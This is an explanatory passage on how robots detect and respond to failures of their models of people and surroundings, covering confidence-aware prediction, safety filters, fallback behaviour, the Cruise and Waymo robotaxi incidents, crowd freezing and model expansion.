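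The earlier example of the child kicking a ball shows why the range of β values matters. The child drifted toward the robot in 25% of glimpses, and the robot's belief settled on "walking straight", which predicts 10%. Adding one vague entry that predicts 50% would not have helped, because its divergence from the truth is 0.13, larger than the 0.09 for walking straight. With a range of β values, one would predict about 25%, and the robot's belief would settle on it. The robot would then expect the right number of drifts, but it still wouldn't know that the child may dart after the ball.

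### Letting old evidence fade

A model can fit a person well for a minute and then stop fitting, so Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift back toward an even spread between observations. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, extended this work. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis that includes the extension, gives the later version of the rule:

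belief before the next observation = (1 − ε) × present belief + ε × initial belief

The setting ε is the chance, at each step, that the right β has changed and the robot must return to its initial belief.

Without this rule, the robot would react slowly after a long period without surprises. If the pedestrian in the example had taken 40 steps straight ahead, it would take three consecutive steps to the left to overturn the robot's belief in β = 10. With ε at 10%, one step to the left is enough, and it cuts that belief from 96% to about 0.5%. The robot also regains trust in its model sooner. After the single surprise in the table, it takes three steps straight ahead to bring the belief in β = 10 back above one half, compared with twelve if old evidence never fades.

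The drawback is that the robot can never trust its model completely. Even after a pedestrian has walked straight for a very long time, the robot still assigns a 0.9% probability to a step left when ε is 10%, and 1.7% when ε is 20%. If such a step would cause a collision, a planner that limits collision probability to 1% could never pass on that side with ε at 20%, however predictably the pedestrian walked.

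### Flying around people

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in each of three layouts, 48 walks in all, with a motion-capture system that measured positions about 235 times a second. They replayed each walk in a simulation where a small quadcopter had to cross the same space. They compared a quadcopter that adjusted β with one that kept it at 0.05, and so hardly trusted its predictions, and one that kept it at 10.

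| Layout | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Coffee spill the robot doesn't know about | Largest with adjusted β | Shortest with adjusted β |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adjusted β |

The adjusting robot was therefore at least as good as the others in every layout. We would expect it to beat the robot that always trusted its model. More surprisingly, the robot with β = 0.05, which expected people to go almost anywhere, came closer to them around the coffee spill than the adjusting robot did.

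The 1% limit may be part of the reason. The room was 3.66 m on each side, and the quadcopter had to stay out of a 0.3 m by 0.3 m square around the person. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance that this square covers any given spot is only about 0.7%, though the planner also enlarged the square to allow for the quadcopter's tracking errors, which raises the figure. With a prediction this spread out, the planner can treat every spot as safe enough. Bajcsy similarly notes that positions above the 1% limit make up a smaller share of the places the person could reach as the prediction extends further ahead. A robot that spreads its predictions when trust falls may also need a lower limit.

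The limit is also looser than it sounds, because the planner uses the highest risk at any single moment in place of the risk over the whole path, which would take too long to compute. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to make up for it.

The journal extension used five values of β and added simulated cars that swerved around a pothole or turned onto an unmapped road. Bajcsy also describes flights with a real quadcopter and a person who turned to avoid a spill. With β fixed at 20, the quadcopter kept predicting that the person would walk straight, and Bajcsy calls the result a collision in one part of the thesis and almost a collision in another. With an adjusted β, the quadcopter made a small correction and avoided the person. These flights show that the method runs fast enough on a real robot, but the thesis's comparison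 of distances and times comes from the same 48 walks. The simulation replayed recordings of those walks, so the people could not react to the quadcopter.

### Learned predictors and other drivers

Many newer predictors are neural networks that don't assign values to actions, so they have no β to adjust. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the idea to a network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration as bell curves. It divides the predicted variance by a β between 0.03 and 1. A β of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and lowering it to 0.03 makes the standard deviation almost six times as large.

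Nakamura and Bansal's system uses the adjusted prediction to work out a range of likely actions, and then every position the other car could reach within three seconds by taking them. Recomputing that region whenever trust changes would be too slow, so they train a second neural network beforehand to give the region for any range of actions. A collision check then takes about 4 milliseconds. The robot's car avoids the whole region, so no part of it becomes acceptable just because the probability is spread more thinly.

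They tested this on two recorded scenes, which they chose because such events are rare in the training data. The predictor was Trajectron++, one of the two networks from Shah and colleagues' driving tests. In both scenes, the robot's car approached an intersection at 21 m/s.

| Scene | Distance from the stop line when the car detected the danger, β adjusted | Same, β not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Driver makes a U-turn from the far lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
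| Driver runs a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

With adjustment, the car braked at less than 5 m/s² and stopped before the line. Without it, the car braked at its limit of 10 m/s² and still crashed in both scenes, because stopping from 21 m/s at that rate takes 22 m.

The factor here grows only after a surprise, so the car can use the original predictions the rest of the time. By contrast, the padding in Shah and colleagues' tests was constant, and it did little for this network. However, Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest β by hand until both scenes went well, and two scenes are too few to tell how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

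The region is also narrower than the phrase "safety assurance" suggests. At each moment, the method keeps only the middle 7.5% of the predicted distribution for steering and for acceleration. At the lowest trust, that range covers about 41% of the network's original distribution, by our calculation. The region is larger than these percentages imply because it allows the driver to hold the most extreme action in the range for all three seconds. Even so, when the robot barely trusts the network, it still ignores actions that the network rated as fairly likely.

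Bajcsy's thesis describes another successor, developed with Ran Tian and others, that accounts for drivers reacting to each other. A safety monitor watches the robot's planner and takes control when a collision is about to become unavoidable. If the monitor assumes that the other driver may do anything, it interferes constantly. The adjusted monitor guards only against actions that are plausible for a driver who is either leading the interaction or giving way. As β falls, it goes back to guarding against every possible action. The table shows how often each monitor took control in a simulated roundabout, with 20 runs for each kind of driver.

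| Other driver | Monitor that assumes anything | Monitor with adjusted trust |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3% | 4.7% |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8% | 7.3% |
| Holds the controls steady and ignores the robot | 42.1% | 41.7% |

The robot did not crash with either monitor. A version that kept the model of leading and giving way but could not lower its trust in that model crashed in 25% of runs with the driver who ignored the robot. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that adjusting trust prevents collisions, although no crashes in 20 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

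The researchers also tried adjusting trust in a model that leaves out how drivers react to each other. The model fit close encounters so poorly that trust stayed low throughout, and the monitor took over nearly as often as the one that assumed drivers might do anything. Adjusting trust limits the harm from a bad model, but the robot gets work done only if the model is right much of the time.

### Corrections the robot can't explain

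A robot can also be wrong about what somebody wants. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and its designer has listed two possible wishes: to keep the cup low or to keep it away from a laptop. A person pushes the arm away because she wants it farther from her, a wish that isn't on the list. The push happens to lower the cup slightly, so the robot learns to keep cups low. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) notes that even robots that track their uncertainty about which listed wish is right make this mistake, because they assume that one of them is.

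The robot can recognise such a push because it is an inefficient way to achieve anything on the list. Somebody who wanted the cup lower, for example, would have pushed it straight down. Bobu and colleagues therefore let the robot estimate how relevant each correction is to its list, and learn less from those that seem irrelevant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wish starts at 50%. The sideways push has a probability of 0.09% if the person wants the cup low and 0.01% if she is thinking of the laptop. A robot that trusts its list raises "keep it low" to 90%, because that wish makes the push nine times as likely, even though the push is unlikely under both. Suppose instead that the robot starts with a 10% belief that neither wish explains her behaviour, in which case the push has a probability of 1%. The push then raises that belief to 69% and "keep it low" to only 62%. If her push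 had fitted the list, with probabilities of 9% and 1%, this robot would have raised "keep it low" to 89%, almost as high as the robot that trusts its list.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), by the same group, extends the method to whole demonstrations and calls the quantity "situational confidence". The researchers used an arm with seven joints, and the project's web page, *Robot Learning under Misspecification*, lists a study with 12 people, a small group for judging how the method handles the many ways people push a robot. The caution also makes more work for the person, because a robot that rightly ignores a misleading push still doesn't detect that it is too close to her, and she will have to push it again.

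### Where the model works

A single level of trust suits a model that fails at certain times, but not one that fails in certain places. *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models* (Ratner, 2022) gives the example of Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot designed for space stations. The robot plans a path past a fan that isn't in its model, and the air pushes it into an obstacle. Its model of its own motion works fine in the rest of the room, so lowering trust everywhere would make the robot needlessly cautious.

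Ratner's method compares the path the robot planned with the one it actually followed. Where they differ, the robot records the discrepancy and adds a penalty to actions likely to produce it again. Suppose the path past the fan is 10 m long, the detour is 14 m, and each metre off course counts as 10 m of extra travel. If the fan pushes the robot half a metre off course, the short path scores 15 m, so the robot takes the detour. It doesn't have to learn how moving air affects a floating robot, which would be much harder. Ratner tested the method in simulations with a hidden wire, with a fan, and with three fans and a wire. He also tested it on the real Astrobee with an unseen wire.

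Ratner also describes earlier work that trains a classifier to predict where a model will be wrong and consults it during planning. This can warn the robot about a place it has never visited, if the place resembles ones where the model failed in training. A map built only from the robot's own discrepancies needs at least one bad experience, which is acceptable if a fan gently pushes the robot but not if the robot falls down the stairs.

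Avoiding a place also stops the robot from learning that the place has become safe. If somebody switches off the fan, the robot will keep taking the detour, just as the robot that planned for the worst case never tested the polished floor. One remedy, similar to the fading rule for β, is to shrink the penalties a little each day. The robot will then eventually try the short path again, although it will sometimes find the fan still running.

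### What a lower β can't express

The robot can infer from a drop in β that something is wrong, but not what. After the step to the left in the first example, the robot gives another step left and a step right a 28% chance each. A pedestrian going around a spill may well be more likely to continue left, but lowering β only makes the prediction more even. The robot therefore gives up room on the right unnecessarily.

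Considering more goals helps if the person's actual goal is among them. Suppose the robot also considers a door on the left, with a prior of 20%, and someone heading for it values a step left at 0 and the other two steps at −1. After the same step, the probability of the door rises to 81%, and the belief in β = 10 falls only from 80% to 72%, because the door explains the step well. Fisac and colleagues already allowed for several goals in this way, but the number of combinations grows quickly, since ten values of β and ten goals make a hundred. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) estimates goals and β together, lets both change over time, and approximates the predictions by sampling on a graphics processor so that the robot can compute them as it moves.

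Ratner uses a similar idea for faults in the robot itself. If a person grabs a robot arm and one joint locks, low trust in the normal model isn't enough to determine how the arm should move. Ratner's estimator therefore keeps a few models in use, adds one from a longer prepared list when none of them fits the measurements, and drops those it no longer needs. In Ratner's experiments, it identified the right model more often, and with less computation, than a standard method that keeps every model in use.

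A more serious limitation is that the robot loses trust in its model only after a surprise. After watching the pedestrian walk straight for a long time, the robot gives a step left a probability of 0.9%, so a 1% limit allows it to pass within one step of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian then steps left, they collide before the robot has any reason to lower its trust. Sensor errors can also make the robot lose trust in a model that is working. Fisac and colleagues had very precise position measurements, but a robot that relies on an ordinary camera may detect sideways steps that nobody took.

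Ratner and Bajcsy both describe how a robot can be cautious before anything surprising happens, by trusting its model only about what is very unlikely. Suppose the model gives a pedestrian a 60% chance of turning left, 35% of turning right, 4.9% of going straight on and 0.1% of turning back. An ordinary planner may accept the small risk of crossing the path straight ahead. The cautious planner discards only the options below, say, 1% and treats the other three as equally possible, so its plan would be the same if the 4.9% should have been 50%. This approach is less conservative than planning for every possible movement, which in one of their examples forced the robot to leave the room. But it fails if the model gives almost no probability to something that people actually do. At β = 10, the step to the left has a probability of 0.005%, so the planner would discard it.

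Even with no trust in its model, the robot predicts only actions that its designer has listed. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) uses β to represent whether a person is concerned about danger, and mixes the predicted best action with random ones. It notes that the planner's effectiveness depends crucially on which actions are listed. For the quadcopter, Fisac and colleagues assumed that people either stand still or walk at about 1 m/s. At β = 0, the robot therefore expects the person to be within 1 m of where they started after one second, but a child running at 3 m/s could be 3 m away. The designer could raise the assumed speed to 3 m/s, but the area where the robot expects the person to be would then be nine times as large, even for adults who are walking.

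## Falling back to safe behaviour without abandoning the task

A robot that detects its model is failing needs a way to act that depends less on that model. Engineers usually pair a capable planner with a much simpler controller they trust, and add a rule for switching between them. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, calls this the Simplex architecture and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its backup used control laws from the older 747.

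The rule has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 3 m/s along a path toward a busy road, and its simple, trusted controller only brakes. At the start of each second, the controller can cut the speed by 1 m/s, and the robot travels at the new speed for that second. Wet leaves may carry it up to 0.5 m further in each second that it is moving. In the worst case, the robot covers 2.5 m in the first second of braking and 1.5 m in the next, so it needs 4 m to stop.

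If the robot is 8 m from the road, the planner can continue at full speed for another second, because the robot will still be at least 4.5 m away. At 7 m, another second could leave it only 3.5 m from the road, which is too close. The rule must therefore switch to the safe behaviour at 7.5 m, before anything has gone wrong, because waiting for visible trouble would make it switch too late.

### Working backward from failure

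The switching rule above tests one particular controller. A *safety filter* asks whether any sequence of actions could still avoid failure. It lets the planner's actions through unchanged unless one would lead to a state from which failure can't be avoided, and then substitutes a safer action. Its worst-case calculation resembles the one for robust planning:

safety value of a state = the smaller of (margin now) and (the largest, over all actions, of the lowest safety value of the next state under any allowed disturbance)

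The margin measures how far the robot is from failure. Here it is the distance to the road, and it is negative once the robot is on the road. Ordinary planning adds up rewards, so high rewards later can make up for a low one earlier. This formula keeps only the smallest margin, so a robot that crosses the road intact still has a negative value.

If braking is the only option, a robot travelling at 3 m/s and 3.5 m from the road has a safety value of 3.5 − 4, or −0.5 m. If it could also turn onto the grass within 2 m, the value would be positive. The filter could then leave the planner in control for longer, so a robot with a better fallback has to use it less often.

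The calculation takes a lot of computing, however. With 100 possible values for each variable, three variables, such as position in two directions and heading, give a million states to evaluate, and six give a trillion. The filter also relies on its own model, which can be wrong. If ice lets the robot slide 1 m further each second instead of half a metre, a filter built for wet leaves would allow another second at full speed from 7.6 m, and the robot could end up 1.4 m into the road. Engineers can reduce this risk by assuming generous limits on slipping, but the disturbances that affect a robot arm handling objects by camera can't be listed so simply.

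### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter for robots of this kind. It uses a world model to predict where each action would lead, and a classifier to recognise failures such as a toppled block. But a world model can predict a safe outcome in situations its training didn't cover. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that never appeared in training. In the next predicted image, the car has jumped to a safe place, so an ordinary filter would allow the move.

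UNISafe counts such a step as a failure in its own right. It trains several small networks to predict the world model's next state and measures how much they disagree, after subtracting the part that each network attributes to chance. The margin in the safety formula then becomes

margin = the smaller of (distance from known failures) and (a constant × (threshold − disagreement))

When the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the margin is negative, just as it is when a block falls. The backward calculation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. This version doesn't account for a worst-case disturbance, so it doesn't guard against bad luck in familiar situations.

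The disagreement has to be measured on the present state and the action together, because an imagined outcome can look familiar even when the action is unfamiliar in that state. In the simulated car task, a filter whose detector used only the imagined states recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while UNISafe recognised 95%. Two simpler measures that also used the action came close to UNISafe in overall accuracy, so much of the gain comes from assessing the state and action together rather than from the exact formula.

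Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on recordings kept out of training. Raising the threshold by 0.3 in the car task cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%. As with FIPER, the conformal guarantee covers only false alarms.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers tested several ways of filtering the same learned controller, using 1,000 starting positions.

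| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating chance from ignorance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that guarded only against known failures. Fewer than half of the prevented failures became successes, and in the rest the arm ran out of time. The variant in the last row failed slightly less often, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Even if it is real, the variant is the better choice only when a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task. Pessimism helps when it is directed at the steps the model can't predict reliably, but two general methods of making learned values pessimistic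 failed more often than all of these filters, at 33% and 41%.

The researchers also used a real robot arm to play Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained the system on 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. When they replayed 50 movement sequences that had brought the tower down, the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. A person steering the arm by remote control could still tilt and pull blocks freely until a movement put the tower at risk.

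If the fallback action is unfamiliar too, Seo and colleagues have the robot halt and ask for a person. Images very unlike the training data made it do this, but a block of a different colour did not, because the networks still agreed about what would happen. Halting suits an arm beside a tower, but a flying robot can't stay where it is without doing harm, and neither can some wheeled robots.

### When the fallback depends on a diagnosis

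A robot with several fallbacks has to choose one, often before it knows what has gone wrong. Peddi and Bezzo give their wheeled robot a separate controller for each fault on a list. They also record how far the robot strays from its path under every combination of controller and fault.

Suppose the robot is 80% sure of a weak motor and 20% sure of a faulty wheel sensor. With the controller for a weak motor, it strays 10 cm from its path if the motor is at fault and 60 cm if the sensor is. With the controller for a faulty sensor, it strays 25 cm if the motor is at fault and 15 cm if the sensor is. The first controller strays less on average, 20 cm compared with 23 cm. But if there is an obstacle 40 cm from the path, the first controller has a 20% chance of hitting it and the second has none, so Peddi and Bezzo's method picks the second. The robot keeps driving, a little less accurately on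 average, and collects evidence that will let it switch to a better controller later.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a fallback that was right under only one diagnosis of the situation caused severe injuries. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. As its fallback, it then drove forward about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, with the woman trapped underneath.

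The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise's directors and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to the report, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over, out of the way of traffic. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track them as a person.

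Pulling over is a sensible response to a scraped door, but the taxi should not have relied on one uncertain diagnosis to decide whether to move. Staying put after a minor scrape would block a lane for a while, whereas moving after a more serious crash could badly injure someone. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a crash like this one.

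### When standing still does the harm

Two years later, the problem was that cars stayed put. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first, according to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and cars stood waiting for an answer.

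Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator, each lasting at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted each stoppage as a separate vehicle. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. Somebody had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

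At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative describing a "small number of instances". That fits the known cases, but the transport agency SFMTA and the emergency services caution in the city's filing that their records can't give a complete picture.

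It is also unclear how many of the stops were necessary. Waymo notes in its filing to the regulator that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help to proceed. For one car at one dark junction, waiting for a second opinion does little harm and may prevent a crash. The harm grows when hundreds of cars wait at once, and no single car's calculation includes that. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could mean moving another first.

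Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo delayed suspending the service so that passengers could reach their destinations, and accepted the risk of further stops in the meantime. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars need not send a request at each dark signal. It has also given its emergency-hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

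These changes did not end the stoppages. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes about a dozen Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco in July 2026, some until their batteries ran out. A car in gridlock may have no better option, but a fallback that uses power can't last indefinitely.

By November 2026, Waymo faced regulatory action for the opposite error. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that California barred its cars from freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States. It knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy. The report doesn't link the incidents to the changes made after the power cut, but they show why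 making a car more hesitant or more decisive everywhere can't solve the problem.

### Why a cautious robot freezes

A robot can also stop when it has no fault, without raising an alarm or asking anyone a question. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, which arises when a planner predicts the movement of each person in a crowd separately. As the predictions widen, they cover more of the space ahead, until every path looks unsafe and the robot stands still or makes needless detours.

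Suppose two people are walking toward the delivery robot in a hall 4 m wide, one of them 1 m from the left wall and the other 1 m from the right. The robot must keep its centre at least 0.5 m from theirs. The standard deviation of its prediction of their sideways positions grows by 10 cm for every second ahead, and the planner adds two standard deviations to the 0.5 m. One second ahead, each person blocks 0.7 m to either side, which leaves a gap of 0.6 m between the blocked areas. Three seconds ahead, each blocks 1.1 m to either side, and the blocked areas cover the full width of the hall.

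The gap closes for any meeting more than 2.5 seconds away. If the robot loses trust in its model and doubles the standard deviation, the gap closes at 1.25 seconds. A robot that responds to doubt only by widening its predictions will therefore freeze sooner. (This applies to planners that avoid the whole region where a person is likely to be, not to those that, like the quadcopter's, limit the risk at each spot.)

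According to Trautman and Krause, better predictions of each person's movements are not enough to get a robot through a crowd. If a row of people fills the hall from wall to wall, the robot has no way through, even with a perfect forecast of where they would walk if it weren't there. People normally get through such crowds because others make room for them.

### Keeping the robot moving

One remedy is to plan for what the robot will learn on the way. An ordinary plan is a single path that has to be safe for everything the two people might do over the next three seconds. A *contingency plan* has branches. Only its first part has to be safe in every case, and each later branch has to be safe only given the observations that would lead the robot to take it. *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) develops such a planner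 for cars.

Suppose the robot and the two people in the hall start 6 m apart and move toward each other, each at 1 m/s. A robot that freezes waits 6 seconds for the people to reach it and walk around it. A robot with a branching plan drives on for 2 seconds and looks again. If the people have kept to their lines, the gap is open, and the robot passes them one second later without losing any time. Otherwise it stops and waits 2 seconds for them to reach it. If the gap is open 70% of the time, the average delay is 0.6 seconds instead of 6, ignoring the time needed to brake and start again.

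The plan works because the robot can still stop when it takes its second look, the same condition as in the switching rule. It also requires the second look to be informative, so if fog or a crowd hides the people until the last moment, the robot gains nothing by driving closer. Another limit is that the number of branches grows quickly, since three people with two possible behaviours each make eight.

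Trautman and Krause's own remedy is to predict the people and the robot together. They start from separate predictions for everybody, including the robot, and multiply the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

factor = 1 − α × exp(−distance² ÷ (2 × h²))

The setting α determines how strongly people avoid each other, and h determines the distance at which they start. With an α of 0.99 and an h of 0.5 m, the factor is about 0.09 for two people who pass 20 cm apart and 0.87 for two who pass 1 m apart. This makes paths in which everybody shifts a little to make room about ten times as probable, relative to paths in which they brush past each other. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination of paths.

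Trautman, Ma, Murray and Krause (2015), in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, tested this approach in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best joint planner. At densities of up to nearly 0.8 people per square metre, the joint planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. This is much stronger evidence than a replay of recorded walks, because the people could react to the robot. But the method relies on people making room, and somebody looking at a phone may not, so a robot with a joint model still needs to check that it can stop in time.

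Slowing down is a simpler remedy. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.1 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, but only 12.5 cm from 0.5 m/s. If it has half a metre of clear floor ahead, it can keep moving at up to √(2 × 1 × 0.5), or 1 m/s, and still stop within that distance, ignoring its reaction time. If it does hit something at a third of its normal speed, the impact has a ninth of the energy. But at that speed it also spends three times as long near people, and a slow vehicle on a fast road is itself a hazard.

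For some tasks, even a slow robot can't make progress if its rules forbid all contact. A robot that helps a disabled person put on a jacket has to work within centimetres of an arm that the sleeve partly hides. In the doctoral thesis *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, Li (2025) notes that a ban on any contact can make such a robot freeze. Li's planner counts a movement as safe if it avoids collision or makes only low-impact contact. Li reports that this cut the time needed for dressing tasks by 78% without compromising safety.

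We should not expect savings of that size elsewhere, because dressing somebody is an unusually good case, in which the robot moves slowly and the person expects to be touched. Besides saving time, limiting impact instead of banning contact helps when the robot is wrong about where the person is, as it sometimes will be. In Li's experiments, the box that the robot drew around the person's hidden elbow contained it 92% of the time. When the elbow is outside the box, a ban on contact doesn't protect the person, but a limit on the robot's speed and force still reduces the harm. The designer still has to know what counts as low impact for each person, because a push that a healthy adult would barely notice could injure somebody with brittle bones.

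### When many robots ask for help at once

Asking a person is often the best fallback for a single robot, as it was for the kitchen robot that asked which bowl to use. For a fleet, asking works better when the robots ask at different times.

Suppose that 800 robotaxis each ask for help once an hour, for unrelated reasons, and that each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, fewer than seven helpers are busy, and a staff of 15 would almost always be enough. If a power failure then causes every car to ask for help at a dark traffic signal after every two minutes of driving, answering all of them without delay would take about 160 helpers.

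According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. In this example, 70 helpers could answer 140 requests a minute, enough to keep only 280 cars driving. The other 520 would be standing still, for almost four minutes at a time. If the cars asked at only one signal in four, the same 70 helpers would have hardly any queue. The example is greatly simplified, and not all of Waymo's 800 cars were in the area at once, but it shows how a moderate change in the cars' caution can overwhelm a staff that had seemed more than large enough.

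San Francisco's emergency managers also had to wait to reach Waymo during the power cut. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, which could cause even more requests and might also cut the connections that remote help depends on.

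Hiring enough staff for the worst day would leave most of them idle on every other day. Waymo's message to the whole fleet is a cheaper solution, because hundreds of cars had sent essentially the same query. It also removes a safeguard, since an answer that is wrong for one junction now reaches every car. During the power cut, for example, police officers directed traffic at some of the dark junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would have been a mistake. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned officers directing traffic. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view.

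Passers-by can also help, and there are usually some wherever a robot gets stuck. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested this by deliberately stranding a small delivery robot in front of ambiguous obstacles, such as a puddle full of leaves. A pair of lenses flipped open on top of the robot, and anyone who looked in saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for advice. The researchers wanted to arouse curiosity without making strangers feel obliged to help. In the first days, most people walked past without paying much attention. Adding a waving flag did not attract significantly more people, so the researchers also tried a beep. A robot that relies on passers-by may therefore wait a long time, so it needs to stop where waiting does no harm.

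## Extending the model when something unforeseen appears

A robot can fall back safely and still have no way to finish its job. Suppose the delivery robot comes to a glass door that somebody installed overnight. Pushing a metal plate beside the door opens it, but the robot's model contains only walls, people and floors. The laser from its range sensor passes through the glass, so the robot drives up to the door and stops there with its wheels still turning.

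The model can attribute wheels that turn without moving the robot to either a slippery floor or a person leaning against the robot. More data can shift belief from one explanation to the other, and lower confidence in the model can make the robot more careful about both. But neither explanation gives the robot a reason to push the plate that opens the door, so changing their probabilities will not get it through. Adding a catch-all category isn't enough either. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of open-world recognition, explains that a learning system may not register unknown inputs as uncertain, so it may never assign them to that category.

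To get through, the robot has to repair its model:

1. Notice the problem. The wheels have turned far enough for 2 m, but the robot hasn't moved.
2. Locate the faulty part. The robot can still reverse normally, so its model of the wheels works and the trouble lies at this spot.
3. Propose an addition, such as a transparent door that the plate opens.
4. Test the proposal cheaply, by pushing the plate and trying to move forward.
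5. Resume the delivery with the door in the model.

A quick test can be worth running even when the proposal is unlikely to be right. Suppose a push takes 5 seconds and the detour takes 240. With a 20% chance that the plate opens the door, pushing first takes an average of 5 + 0.8 × 240, or 197 seconds, which is faster than going straight to the detour. Pushing first saves time on average whenever the chance is above 5 ÷ 240, or about 2%. But this assumes that a wrong guess only wastes time. If the plate might be a fire alarm, the robot should ask somebody first.

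### How HUME guesses what is missing

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, built a system called HUME that makes and tests such guesses in homes. HUME starts with a deliberately incomplete model, which consists of a map of rooms, furniture and known objects, and a set of rules that give each action's conditions and effects. To pick something up, for example, the robot needs an empty hand and must be at the object's location, which must be open. In the real-world tests, the robot knew where the large furniture and appliances were but not where any small object was.

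Suppose somebody asks for a heated chicken burger on the coffee table. A language model, GPT-4.1, turns the request into a logical goal: an object that is a burger, is chicken, is hot and is on the coffee table. HUME compares this goal with its model and finds no burger. The language model sorts the missing properties into fixed attributes, such as "chicken", and states that an action can bring about, such as "hot". It then proposes its best guesses, each with a condition for testing it. The paper gives these examples of the three kinds:

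| Kind of guess | Example | What the robot needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An object exists | There may be a plate in the fridge | To be at the fridge, with the door open |
| An object has an attribute | The plate is orange | To be holding the plate |
| An action has an effect | Pressing a button turns on the kitchen light | To be in the kitchen |

The planner marks each guess as true, false or unknown, and it can add a check to the plan like any other action. It plans as though every check will succeed, but it gives an action on an object with an unchecked guess a penalty of 10, compared with 1 for an ordinary action. The robot can't avoid this penalty when it picks up an unchecked drink, because it can read the label only while holding the can. Putting the can on the table unchecked would add another 10, so the planner tends to put the check before the delivery.

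To check whether an object exists, HUME compares the guess with what its object detectors find at that location. For attributes and effects, it shows camera images to a vision-language model and asks whether the guess is right. It adds confirmed guesses to its model. When a guess fails, the language model receives the record of what the robot has tried and proposes another guess. The robot then makes a new plan.

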